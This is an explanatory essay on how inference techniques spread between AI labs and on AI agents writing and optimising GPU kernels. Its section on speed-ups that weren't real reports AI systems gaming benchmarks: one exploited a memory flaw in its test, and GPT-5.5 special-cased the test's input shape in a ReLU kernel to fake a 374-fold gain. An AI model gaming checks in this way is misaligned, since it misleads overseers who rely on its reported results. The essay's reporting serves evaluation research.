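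He does give examples of secrets that mattered. For about ten months before it released o1, OpenAI kept quiet about its work on training models to reason step by step. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how to balance model size against training data before DeepMind published the rule, known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Both are public now, and he suspects companies have fewer such secrets than they used to.

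Shlegeris concedes in a footnote that developers of open models probably relied heavily on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A distilled model can score well even if its developer never discovered the methods behind the original, so the gap in scores understates the gap in methods. This objection is weaker for inference, because a model's answers don't contain the kernels or cache layout used to produce them. Distillation can still make inference cheaper indirectly, by letting a smaller model do the work of a larger one.

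The replies to Shlegeris's post disagree about the facts as well as the conclusion. One commenter had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more knowledge flows between labs than from labs to open developers. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with the small gap, and suggested that distillation might matter more than Shlegeris thinks, open models might be worse than they look, or the secrets might not matter much.

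Another commenter denied that the gap is small, arguing that open developers concentrate on the coding and agent tasks that benchmarks measure, and are less careful to keep test questions out of their training data. But this commenter still agreed with Shlegeris that secret methods give the closed labs little advantage, and attributed their lead mostly to computing power. So a large gap wouldn't prove that the closed labs have better methods either.

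Two other replies concern things that no leaked document would contain. Staff hear about promising ideas years before anyone knows whether they will work. They can also run experiments themselves or question the people who did, which one commenter thought teaches more than reading all the results. This agrees with what Collins found about lasers, and suggests that outsiders would still be some way behind even if everything were published.

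Neither side has enough evidence about inference. Shlegeris relies on how good the models are, but equally good models can differ several-fold in what they cost to run, which benchmark scores wouldn't show. His critics can't name the secrets they believe in or say how much difference those secrets make. That is understandable if they are bound to silence, but it leaves others nothing to check. A closed lab could supply better evidence by running an open-weight model on its own serving software and publishing its speed alongside vLLM's on the same chips. If the lab's software were much faster, that would show that valuable engineering remains private, while a small difference would support Shlegeris, at least for that model and hardware.

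Shlegeris expects companies to become more secretive if one of them gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about competitors. It could then keep its best models for internal use, and outsiders would have no public prices to work backwards from.

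## How fast do techniques spread between labs, and by what routes?

A technique's adoption lag is the time from its first public description to its announced use by another developer. The table gives the lag for six techniques, using dates from the original papers, model reports and software releases. One of them, multi-token prediction, trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, and the part of the model that makes these predictions can later produce the draft tokens for speculative decoding.

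| Technique | First public description | Announced use by another developer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Stanford researchers, May 2022 | Meta, in LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 months |
| Speculative decoding | Google, November 2022 | Hugging Face, in its Transformers library, May 2023 | 5 months |
| Grouped-query attention | Google, May 2023 | Meta, in Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek, in DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 months |
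| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, in DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | ModelBest, in MiniCPM3, September 2024 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, in V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Z.ai, in GLM-5, February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

Several of the adopters said whose work they were using. In its LLaMA paper, Meta credits Dao and colleagues for the backward pass of its attention code, and in its Llama 2 paper it cites Google's paper on grouped-query attention. DeepSeek wrote that Meta's paper on multi-token prediction had inspired its own version of the technique.

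The lags are approximate. In 2018, Google researchers described a way to guess several tokens and check them together, and counting from then, the lag for speculative decoding is four and a half years. The end date depends on who counts as an adopter. For latent attention, it could be set by MiniCPM3, which has 4 billion parameters, or by Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion and used the technique in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek published it. Any of these lags could also be shorter if an earlier adopter attracted little notice.

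Companies may use a method before anyone publishes it. According to Meta's model card, Llama 2 was trained between January and July 2023. Google's paper on grouped-query attention came out in late May, and Meta may well have been testing the idea already. In June 2024 the chatbot company Character.AI wrote that its models shared a KV cache between neighbouring layers, and noted that a paper from the previous month had proposed something similar. Counting from that paper would give a lag of one month, but Character.AI had probably developed the method on its own.

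The table also includes only techniques that spread, because a technique that no other lab adopted has no lag to record. Labs seldom announce that they tried a method and dropped it. Even successful techniques can take years to spread. Noam Shazeer of Google published multi-query attention in November 2019, and the first language model from outside Google's parent company to use it, the BigCode project's SantaCoder, appeared about three years later. Few organisations had large language models to serve before then.

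### From Native Sparse Attention to GLM-5

DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention in February 2025. Seven months later, it put a different sparse attention design into a product, V3.2-Exp. This design selects single tokens instead of blocks and uses a separate indexer. DeepSeek released the weights and working code, and in December it described the same architecture again in the V3.2 report.

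The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, was using DeepSeek Sparse Attention by February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), its report on a model with 744 billion parameters, states that Z.ai adopted the design and followed DeepSeek's two stages of training. Z.ai first trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, or about 2.8 billion tokens. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention for 20 billion tokens, where DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion.

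Those 20 billion tokens are less than 0.1 per cent of the 28.5 trillion that Z.ai used to train the model. An indexer can be added to a finished dense model, so Z.ai could decide late in training and would still have had the dense model if the experiment had failed. Yuan and colleagues had designed Native Sparse Attention to be used from the start of training, so a developer had to risk a whole training run on it. This difference is probably one reason DeepSeek's later design spread faster.

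Z.ai compared the sparse version with the dense one on texts of 128,000 tokens. The sparse model scored higher on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a text (86.0 against 79.7), but lower on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents (63.0 against 66.3). After identical fine-tuning, the two versions performed equally well. The report overstates the result when it calls the method "lossless by construction", because the indexer can consider every token but the main attention ignores the ones it doesn't select. The lower HotpotQA score was also on the kind of task where MiniMax had found linear attention weak.

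Copying the design still took a good deal of research. DeepSeek's sparse attention works with latent attention, which Z.ai found did worse than grouped-query attention in its own training set-up. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, latent attention scored 48.9 and grouped-query attention 53.3. Z.ai traced the problem to Muon, the procedure it used to update the weights. Muon evens out the update to each matrix as a whole, but in latent attention one matrix serves many attention heads. Z.ai split the matrices by head and applied Muon to each piece separately, which raised the score to 51.8. Z.ai reports that this matches grouped-query attention, though it still scored 1.5 points lower on BBH.

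Z.ai also changed the number of heads. During decode, each head in latent attention compares lists of 576 numbers, versus 128 in ordinary grouped-query attention. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit the H800, and Z.ai thought that choice was wrong for other chips. It therefore used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which reduced the work in decode without changing the amount of computation in training.

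Z.ai also improved on DeepSeek's multi-token prediction in GLM-5. DeepSeek-V3 trains one prediction layer but uses it to guess two tokens ahead, so the second guess is less reliable. Z.ai trained three layers that share the same weights, so the draft model needs no more memory. On Z.ai's private prompts, with four drafting steps, GLM-5 produced 2.76 tokens per step and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 2.55.

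Before adopting DeepSeek Sparse Attention, Z.ai had tested four other kinds of attention that need less compute than dense attention. It tested them on a 9-billion-parameter model, keeping dense attention in half the layers. On RULER with 128,000 tokens, alternating dense layers with sliding windows lowered the score by 30 points, even after further training. Searching for the best layers to convert reduced the drop to 5.7 points, the smallest of the four. In a separate experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek's method lost only 0.35 points after 150 billion tokens of training. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but Z.ai clearly had its own reasons for choosing the method.

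### Sharing selections between layers

The paper on *IndexCache*, the method that lets layers reuse each other's selections, came out a month after GLM-5. Its two lead authors were at Tsinghua University and did the work as interns at Z.ai.

According to Dilbaz and colleagues, Z.ai put the method into GLM-5.2 under the name IndexShare, with one indexer for every four layers. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, also uses it, so the method went from research paper to product in less than five months. This isn't an adoption lag as defined above, because the research and the product came from the same company. The even spacing suggests that Z.ai retrained its indexers to be shared, since *IndexCache* found that even spacing harms a model whose indexers were each trained for a single layer.

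Two other Chinese developers arrived at similar designs. Zan and colleagues at Meituan say their LongCat Sparse Attention extends DeepSeek's method. Its shared indexers also resemble those of *IndexCache*, but both papers cite the same earlier findings that neighbouring layers tend to pick the same tokens. Two teams working from those findings to fix the same slow indexer could easily have reached the same solution independently.

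The origin of the design in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is harder to judge. DeepSeek released the model in September 2026, six months after *IndexCache*, so its engineers had time to use the paper. *IndexCache* divides layers into "Full" and "Shared", and DeepSeek's model has three types called Full, Reindex and Reuse. However, DeepSeek's layers share the KV cache as well as the selection, which makes the model closer to HySparse, another 2026 design in which sparse layers reuse both from an earlier dense layer. It also resembles what Character.AI described in 2024. The timing is consistent with DeepSeek borrowing from any of these designs but doesn't establish that it did.

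*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey by researchers at Alibaba, classifies the attention designs of 58 model releases as of 22 September 2026. Five of the 27 releases from 2026 reuse caches or selections between layers, and none of the earlier ones do. Two of the five are from Z.ai, two from Meituan and one from DeepSeek.

The survey also lists eleven of the best open-weight models, nine of them from developers other than DeepSeek. Four of those nine (GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) use a trained indexer to choose which parts of the context to attend to. MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team each designed their own indexer, but the survey describes both as trained by DeepSeek's recipe, in which the indexer first learns to imitate dense attention. A lab can therefore adopt part of a method without the rest, which a table of dates doesn't show.

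GLM-5.3-Flash combines DeepSeek's sparse attention in 11 layers with a form of linear attention from Moonshot in the other 34. Moonshot's own Kimi K3 uses the company's linear attention in three of every four layers and DeepSeek's latent attention in the fourth. The survey finds that developers' designs still differ despite this borrowing. One of the eleven models, K2-Horizon, still uses ordinary grouped-query attention throughout, and none uses Native Sparse Attention in its original form.

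### How far behind are whole models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In late 2024, it put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark.

Many people in the field had expected the gap to grow. Schneider and Hauser (2024), in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, published an interview with the podcast's hosts, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli. Wang pointed out that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and that no open model had come close to it. He thought the closed models were pulling further ahead. (The conversation seems to have taken place some months before it was published, because the speakers were still waiting for Llama 3.)

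The four-month lag for whole models is close to the typical adoption lag for techniques in the table, but they measure different things. A model's lag runs from when a closed lab releases a better model until an open model scores as well, by any means. A technique's adoption lag starts only when somebody publishes it. If a closed lab keeps a method secret for a year and an open developer adopts it five months after publication, the developer is 17 months behind on that method, even if its model catches up in four months.

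Distillation may also have shortened the lag between models without passing on any inference methods. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers.

All six techniques in the table were published by their inventors, most of whom worked at companies that were releasing open models or still publishing freely. The table is therefore good evidence that public techniques spread within months, but it can't show how long a technique stays inside a company that doesn't publish.

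### Papers, code and shared engines

A detailed paper can be enough for outsiders to rebuild a method. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes how researchers added DeepSeek's indexer to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They left out latent attention because it would have required training the models from scratch, and they kept the original weights frozen while training the indexer. Researchers can use this version to study how the indexer chooses tokens, but they can't use it to measure how well a model performs once it has adapted to sparse attention, as DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models did.

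Researchers can start even sooner when the developer releases the weights. DeepSeek-V4 came out in April 2026, and the reference list of *DashAttention* (2026), a paper on another form of sparse attention, shows that the researchers had opened the technical report by 28 April. *LeanSparse* (2026) uses V4-Flash to test a way of saving GPU memory by moving the main attention's cache entries into the server's ordinary memory and leaving only the indexer's keys on the GPU.

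A serving engine lets researchers test a new technique without building the rest of the system. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* describes a method in which the model itself declares which parts of the text its indexer should search. The team tested it on V4-Flash, running on two B200 chips with vLLM's existing code for sparse attention. The method raised accuracy from 79.1 to 82.1 per cent in their tests.

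Engines spread techniques between companies in the same way. SGLang's support for DeepSeek's sparse attention already covered much of the work needed to serve GLM-5. Dilbaz and colleagues served both models with the same version of SGLang. That version also includes IndexCache, a method from Z.ai's researchers, as a setting, so anyone who runs either model can now try it without writing code.

Developers have a reason to copy a design that inference engines already support. MiniMax decided against linear attention in 2025 partly because it lacked software support, but the engines already supported DeepSeek's method by the time Z.ai adopted it.

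Shared code doesn't always help each model equally, though. Dilbaz and colleagues wrote a kernel that runs the indexer and the sparse attention together. It made DeepSeek-V3.2 faster but didn't help GLM-5, which has half as many index heads. An engineer who moves an optimisation to another model has to measure it again, even if both models use the same attention method.

### Chip makers' engineers

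Chip makers want every popular model to run well on their hardware, so their engineers work on techniques from many labs. FlashAttention-3, a 2024 paper, had authors from Nvidia, Meta, the consultancy Colfax, the cloud company Together AI and two universities. Engineers from a chip maker and from a company that trains models therefore worked on the same kernel, which anyone could use for free.

Nvidia also adds competitors' techniques to its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, and publishes instructions for running them, so a small provider can benefit from work that Nvidia did mainly for its largest customers. Some knowledge probably also spreads privately, because an engineer who has helped one lab fix a slow kernel will recognise the problem at the next, even if a confidentiality agreement forbids mentioning the first. Outsiders cannot tell how much the labs learn this way.

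Techniques that spread between companies may also have to be adapted to different chips. Z.ai reports that it optimised GLM-5 for seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, from the kernels up to the serving software. A kernel written for Nvidia's hardware is of limited use on these platforms, so the engineers have to work from an understanding of the method. This is one reason to doubt that techniques are adopted as quickly on other chips as on Nvidia's.

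### People who change jobs

When Jordan Schneider asked how unpublished knowledge gets out of the leading labs, Wang answered, "honestly, just San Francisco parties." He said that people who studied or worked together meet and talk, and that they often change employers. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Employees who leave may not take documents or code, but they can use what they have learned.

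Shazeer's career is the best-known example of a researcher moving between labs. At Google he helped to invent the transformer, the modern mixture of experts and multi-query attention. He left in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal, worth a reported $2.7 billion, that also licensed the start-up's technology. Less than two years later, in June 2026, he moved to OpenAI.

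Shazeer knows a great deal about making models cheap to run. In 2024, Character.AI described combining multi-query attention, sliding windows, caches shared between layers and 8-bit numbers, and reported that its serving costs had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022. These methods are all public, so OpenAI didn't need to hire him to learn about them. He may bring a better sense of which methods work together and which experiments aren't worth running, along with knowledge of Google's systems that he is not free to share. OpenAI hasn't said what he has changed, and an outsider would find it hard to separate his contribution from everyone else's.

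Earlier moves between labs had mixed results. Fanelli noted that some of Mistral's founders had co-written Meta's LLaMA paper, and that their model was better than LLaMA for its size. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, but he judged that they had by then matched only GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. He concluded that the result depended on what each person had worked on. He also thought that someone might leave with a good idea and be unable to use it, because a large model needs specialists in algorithms, systems and hardware as well as enough machines. Anthropic has long since caught up, so its example shows at most that the knowledge took time to rebuild.

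Employers elsewhere can delay these moves. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its staff in Britain to non-compete terms of up to a year, which is longer than any of the lags in the table. An employee's knowledge of an unpublished kernel or a set of tuned settings might be out of date by the end of a year-long term, though their general judgement would last much longer.

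### Buying the team

A company can also gain a whole group of inference engineers by buying their employer. Nvidia bought two companies that specialised in making models run faster, OctoAI in 2024 and CentML in 2025. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, agreed in November 2024 to buy Neural Magic, one of the main commercial contributors to vLLM. A team that moves together keeps its division of labour and shared habits, which a single new employee can't bring.

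Buying a team doesn't necessarily take its knowledge away from competitors. When Red Hat bought Neural Magic, it gained the people who understood the code best and influence over vLLM's development. But Neural Magic's contributions to vLLM were already public, and Red Hat has continued to develop the engine in the open, so other companies can still use the code.

Some deals leave the original company in place. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the inference technology of Groq, a maker of specialised chips, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still use and sell its technology, but without many of the people who developed it. Google's earlier deal with Character.AI worked in much the same way. The prices cover patents, chips and staff together, so the value of the engineers' know-how can't be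 separated out.

### Alleged theft

Schneider asked his guests whether a government could catch up with OpenAI by stealing GPT-4's weights and reading its emails for a few months. Wang thought it couldn't, because the thief would also need code that matched the weights and experience running very large clusters. Fanelli added that the model was already two years old, and guessed that a thief could find only enough GPUs to serve 30,000 to 50,000 customers.

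This argument is weaker now, because anyone who stole a model with a familiar design could adapt vLLM or SGLang to run it and might need to write only a few kernels. But serving it cheaply to millions of people would still take hardware and skill that don't come with the stolen files.

Trade-secret cases give some idea of what companies think is worth protecting. The case that has progressed furthest is the criminal prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors said he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while working with Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The material covered the machines on which models train and run rather than the models themselves: Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. A jury in San Francisco convicted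 him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The public allegations concern model development in general and don't single out inference. In September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI to prevent harm while the case went on, but didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

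The same month, xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds and runs its data centres. The judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described things the former employees had allegedly done but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a new version. A company that sues a competitor to stop its know-how from spreading therefore has to show more than that the competitor hired engineers who knew something valuable.

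## Can AI systems do this work themselves?

AI agents can already write working kernels, and their developers say they have beaten expert engineers on a few narrow tasks. They do much worse on the kernels that a live service needs, and several of the biggest reported speed-ups turned out to result from faults in the test.

### Propose, test, time, repeat

Kernel work suits automation because a computer can check the result and a failed attempt wastes only a few minutes on one GPU. A test program runs the old and new kernels on the same input, compares their outputs and times both kernels.

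*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop, built at the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. It starts with an operation written in PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write their models. A language model translates the operation into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. If the result doesn't compile or gives wrong numbers, a language model summarises the error and the system tries again.

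Once a kernel works, the system prompts the models to write eight faster ones, showing them up to five earlier kernels ordered from slowest to fastest. Compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute, so other language models first check for mistakes, and the system runs only the four most promising kernels on the GPU. It records how fast they ran and which parts of the work took the time, and uses these measurements in the next round. On Sakana's own tests, the system found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's standard ones.

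The checking models were right only 73 to 82 per cent of the time, so the final check has to be done on the GPU. PyTorch's developers likewise use ordinary code, not a language model, to determine whether an attempt by their own kernel-writing agent has succeeded.

The video company HeyGen ran a loop like this with Claude Code on a program that decodes AI-generated video. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) reports that the program's running time on one H100 fell from 14.47 to 4.79 seconds. Standard early steps, such as switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and using PyTorch's compiler, brought it down to 6.64 seconds. The agent then got stuck adjusting settings that gained a fraction of a per cent, although its own measurements had already revealed the real problem. The program's bookkeeping was breaking the work into pieces too small for the compiler to fuse.

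HeyGen's engineers added a rule that if the agent's last two gains were both below 1 per cent, it had to stop adjusting settings and restructure the most time-consuming part of the program. A few attempts later, the agent rewrote the decoder's caching, and the time dropped to 4.82 seconds. A human had noticed that the agent was wasting its time, although the post's headline claims that there was no human in the loop. The threefold speed-up also somewhat overstates the agent's contribution, because most engineers would have made the early changes anyway. The final version is 1.39 times as fast as the 6.64-second version.

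### From KernelBench to production kernels

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test. It has 250 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole models, and measures how often an AI model writes a kernel that is both correct and faster than PyTorch. In early 2025 the best models managed this on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks. On chains of several operations, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 36 per cent of the time with one attempt and 72 per cent after ten rounds of revision with feedback, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026).

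Those results are now out of date. CUDA Agent, a system trained specifically to write kernels, produced faster code than PyTorch's compiler on every single-operation and chain task and on 92 per cent of the whole models, according to its developers. Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU* gives these figures and points out that they count the tasks on which the agent was faster but don't measure how much faster it was.

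*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven newer models the same tasks but changed the test in two ways. It ran each kernel on extra inputs that the models hadn't seen, and it turned on TF32, a PyTorch setting that the original benchmark had left off. TF32 takes one line of code to turn on and makes PyTorch multiply 32-bit matrices on the chip's fast matrix units, at slightly lower precision. On an H200, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the old rules and 0.88 times under the new ones.

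| Task | Correct kernels | Average speed (PyTorch = 1) | Tasks on which GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 99% | 0.90 | 52% |
| Chains of operations | 99% | 0.85 | 65% |
| Whole models | 96% | 0.92 | 32% |

GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on nearly two-thirds of the chains, but its average speedup there is below 1 because some of its other kernels were very slow. An engineer could keep the fast kernels and use PyTorch for everything else, so the average understates the model's usefulness. The models also couldn't compile, time or revise their work. Each wrote five kernels per task, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. Diario TI argues that the study therefore doesn't refute CUDA Agent's results, which came from an agent that could revise its work.

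*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six agents on tasks recorded from a real serving system. The best reached 10.7 per cent of the speed that the hardware should allow, and none matched the kernel already in use. This may be partly because the agents had seen little code in the specialised languages that the tasks called for, such as AMD's FlyDSL. Even CUDA, which is older than FlyDSL, makes up only about 0.07 per cent of one large collection of training code. Agents could pass by calling PyTorch's existing kernels instead of writing their own. One agent, Qwen3.7-Max, produced correct results on 84.8 per cent of the tasks but used FlyDSL on only 43.8 per cent.

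*FastKernels* (2026) found that kernels with high benchmark scores routinely made the serving engines vLLM and SGLang slower. Benchmarks typically run one kernel on one GPU with artificial inputs, but in a serving engine the kernel has to work with the engine's own memory layout and compiler.

### Speed-ups that weren't real

In February 2025 Sakana said that its "AI CUDA Engineer" wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus. The system had found a flaw in how Sakana's test handled memory. Sakana apologised for the oversight in a statement now at the top of *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

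*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a trick of this kind. The test first computes the right answer with PyTorch, then runs the new kernel and reads its output from memory. If the kernel does nothing, that memory may still contain PyTorch's answer, so the kernel passes and appears extremely fast.

Sakana's researchers later looked for this sort of problem in their own results. Their improved system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but this fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that relied on these flaws had seemed 50 to 120 times as fast as PyTorch. The evaluation organisation METR had found problems with about 40 of KernelBench's tasks.

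Better models still exploit weak tests. One of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study was ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. This gave a speed-up of 374 times. The researchers caught it by testing negative numbers.

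Results can also be overstated even when a kernel isn't designed to exploit the benchmark. KernelBench originally accepted errors of up to 0.01. The outputs of a softmax over 1,000 entries average 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the limit to 0.0001, which would reject such a kernel. Because the first runs on a GPU are often unusually slow, it also ran each kernel 32 times before timing it, instead of once, and averaged over 128 timed runs instead of 10.

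KernelBench also tests each kernel on a single input size. An agent can tune a kernel for that size, but on a live server the batch size and context length change constantly. Speed tests don't measure memory use either. Some 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch, which on a server leaves less memory for KV caches, so the server can handle fewer users at once.

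Researchers now screen for cheating before they compare speeds. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took its comparison kernels from Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 tasks, it checked the kernels that Sakana had marked correct, from fastest to slowest, and used the first that neither cheated nor only called PyTorch.

### What companies report

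Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early success on real workloads. It sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23 per cent on average, and a FlashAttention kernel by 32 per cent. But Gemini's training time fell by only about 1 per cent. AI Infra Summit (2026), an article promoting a rival product, cites this as an example of how kernel gains shrink in a whole system. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 19 per cent of its own time, so a total saving of 1 per cent means that the kernel originally took up only about 5 per cent of training time.

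Agents have since worked on kernels that experts had already spent years improving. NVIDIA's AVO agent worked on attention kernels for seven days and produced versions that beat leading ones by up to 10.5 per cent, according to Menéame's *El nuevo agente autónomo de NVIDIA (AVO) bate a sus propios expertos*. Human experts now get gains of about that size from these kernels.

Together AI, a cloud company, makes a broader claim for its Together Compiler, in which agents rewrite and fuse the kernels of a whole model. The company compares the result with a megakernel, a single kernel that runs the entire model. Normally a GPU runs dozens of kernels for each token and pauses briefly between them, and in a small model these pauses add up. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025) explains how a Stanford group wrote a megakernel by hand for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The group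 had to build its own system to run many operations inside one kernel, share on-chip memory between them and make each wait for the results it needed. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) recall in *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* that the megakernel was around 50 per cent faster than the best inference engines for a single request at a time.

Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* reports that the compiler produced 2,118 tokens per second with Llama 3.2 1B on a B200, 28 per cent more than the 1,649 from hand-written megakernels. That speed is physically plausible, because the model's weights take up about 2.5 gigabytes at 16 bits and a B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second, so it could generate at most about 3,200 tokens per second when serving one request at a time. If Together AI tested under those conditions, the compiler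 reached about two-thirds of the limit and the megakernels about half.

But the company made this measurement itself, on a model hundreds of times smaller than those large providers serve. The labour saved could matter more than the 28 per cent. According to Together AI's slides for a 2026 conference, a megakernel needs hand-tuned instructions for each operation, while the compiler is supposed to work on any model after a one-line change.

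When the compiler launched in November 2026, the company claimed a larger gain of up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. Cross (2026) notes in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* that nobody outside the company has checked this. Software for AMD's chips is less mature, so there may have been more room for improvement, as there was when AMD's own engineers sped up DeepSeek-V4 on the same chip.

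Baseten reports smaller gains from using agents to write kernels for image models. One change merged three matrix multiplications into one and fused the steps that follow. With 8-bit numbers, it reduced latency by 15.8 per cent for Qwen-Image but only 1.3 per cent for FLUX.2. With 4-bit numbers, the three multiplications needed different scales, so they had to stay separate, and both models gained less than 1.5 per cent.

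Compilers have always done part of this work. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026) asks whether agents make them unnecessary. The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, think compilers are still needed. Every attempt uses tokens and time, so they want agents to build on a small set of shared, stable tools instead of recreating them for each new kernel. They have an interest in this argument because TVM is such a tool, but the Vortex project supports it.

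### Agents that design sparse attention

New sparse attention methods are tedious to test. Adding one to SGLang took about 2,000 lines of code. The original human-written code for Quest ran 44.4 times slower than SGLang's dense attention because it didn't fit into a modern serving engine. The system described in *Vortex* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the job to a few lines. An agent specifies how to summarise the cached tokens and how to choose among them, and Vortex turns this into kernels that work with SGLang's paged cache.

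The team gave eight research papers and Vortex's documentation to three AI models and asked each for 20 new methods. All 60 ran without human repairs. In tests on the small model Qwen3-1.7B with one H200 GPU, the best methods matched dense attention's accuracy at 2 to 3.1 times its throughput.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 revised its own designs for 18 hours and submitted 92 versions. Throughput rose from 3,437 tokens per second with dense attention to 11,894, or 3.46 times as many. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, was 38.5 per cent with dense attention and 39.0 per cent with the best sparse version, a difference too small to mean anything. Because the agent chose among versions by their AIME24 scores, the test can't show whether that version would do as well on other tasks.

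The agent settled on choosing blocks by their average key, much as MoBA does, so it didn't invent a new kind of attention. It made this method faster by tuning the block size, the number of blocks to read and which layers to leave dense. It tried 92 versions in 18 hours. A good engineer would have tried the same things, but probably fewer versions in that time.

The gain would also be smaller on a bigger model. When the researchers ran the same kind of block selection on MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, throughput rose at most 1.37-fold, because reading weights and moving data between GPUs took up more of each step. They report a 4.7-fold speed-up on another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, but that comparison also has a weak baseline. According to a footnote, the usual fast kernel doesn't support that model's dimensions, so the dense version had to run on a much slower one. Vortex also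 speeds up only decode.

### Anthropic's speed task and hiring test

Anthropic has its models speed up code that trains a small language model. By Anthropic's own figures, its models made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Because this is training code, the task doesn't involve a KV cache or a batch of users. The size of each speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so the improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either figure, if Anthropic kept the original code the same.

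Anthropic also had to redesign the test it uses to hire performance engineers, because its models kept solving it. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use AI tools. More than 1,000 people took the test, starting in early 2024. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the time limit.

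Hume started the test at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and cut the time limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the pass mark in under an hour. It stopped there because, like most applicants, it treated memory bandwidth as ruling out further progress. When Hume told it what speed was achievable, it found a way around the bandwidth limit. The table shows how many clock cycles the program took. The starting figure comes from a guide on Mintlify, and the rest come from Hume.

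| Version | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Starting code for the two-hour test | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4, after many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with improved tools, after many hours | 1,363 |

The best solution by a human with unlimited time was substantially faster than any of these, though Hume doesn't give its cycle count. His account ends with Opus 4.5, and newer models may have matched the human solution.

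Hume next tried a test problem based on one of his hardest real optimisations, rearranging data without causing memory requests to collide. Opus 4.5 solved that as well, and he suspects that its training data included many accounts of engineers struggling with the same problem. He finally succeeded with a set of puzzles that use a tiny instruction set unlike that of any normal chip. Opus 4.5 did badly on these, and his colleagues could still beat it. He regrets that the new test no longer resembles the job. The engineers he hires now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct and simplifying the code that Claude writes.

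### What is still hard to automate

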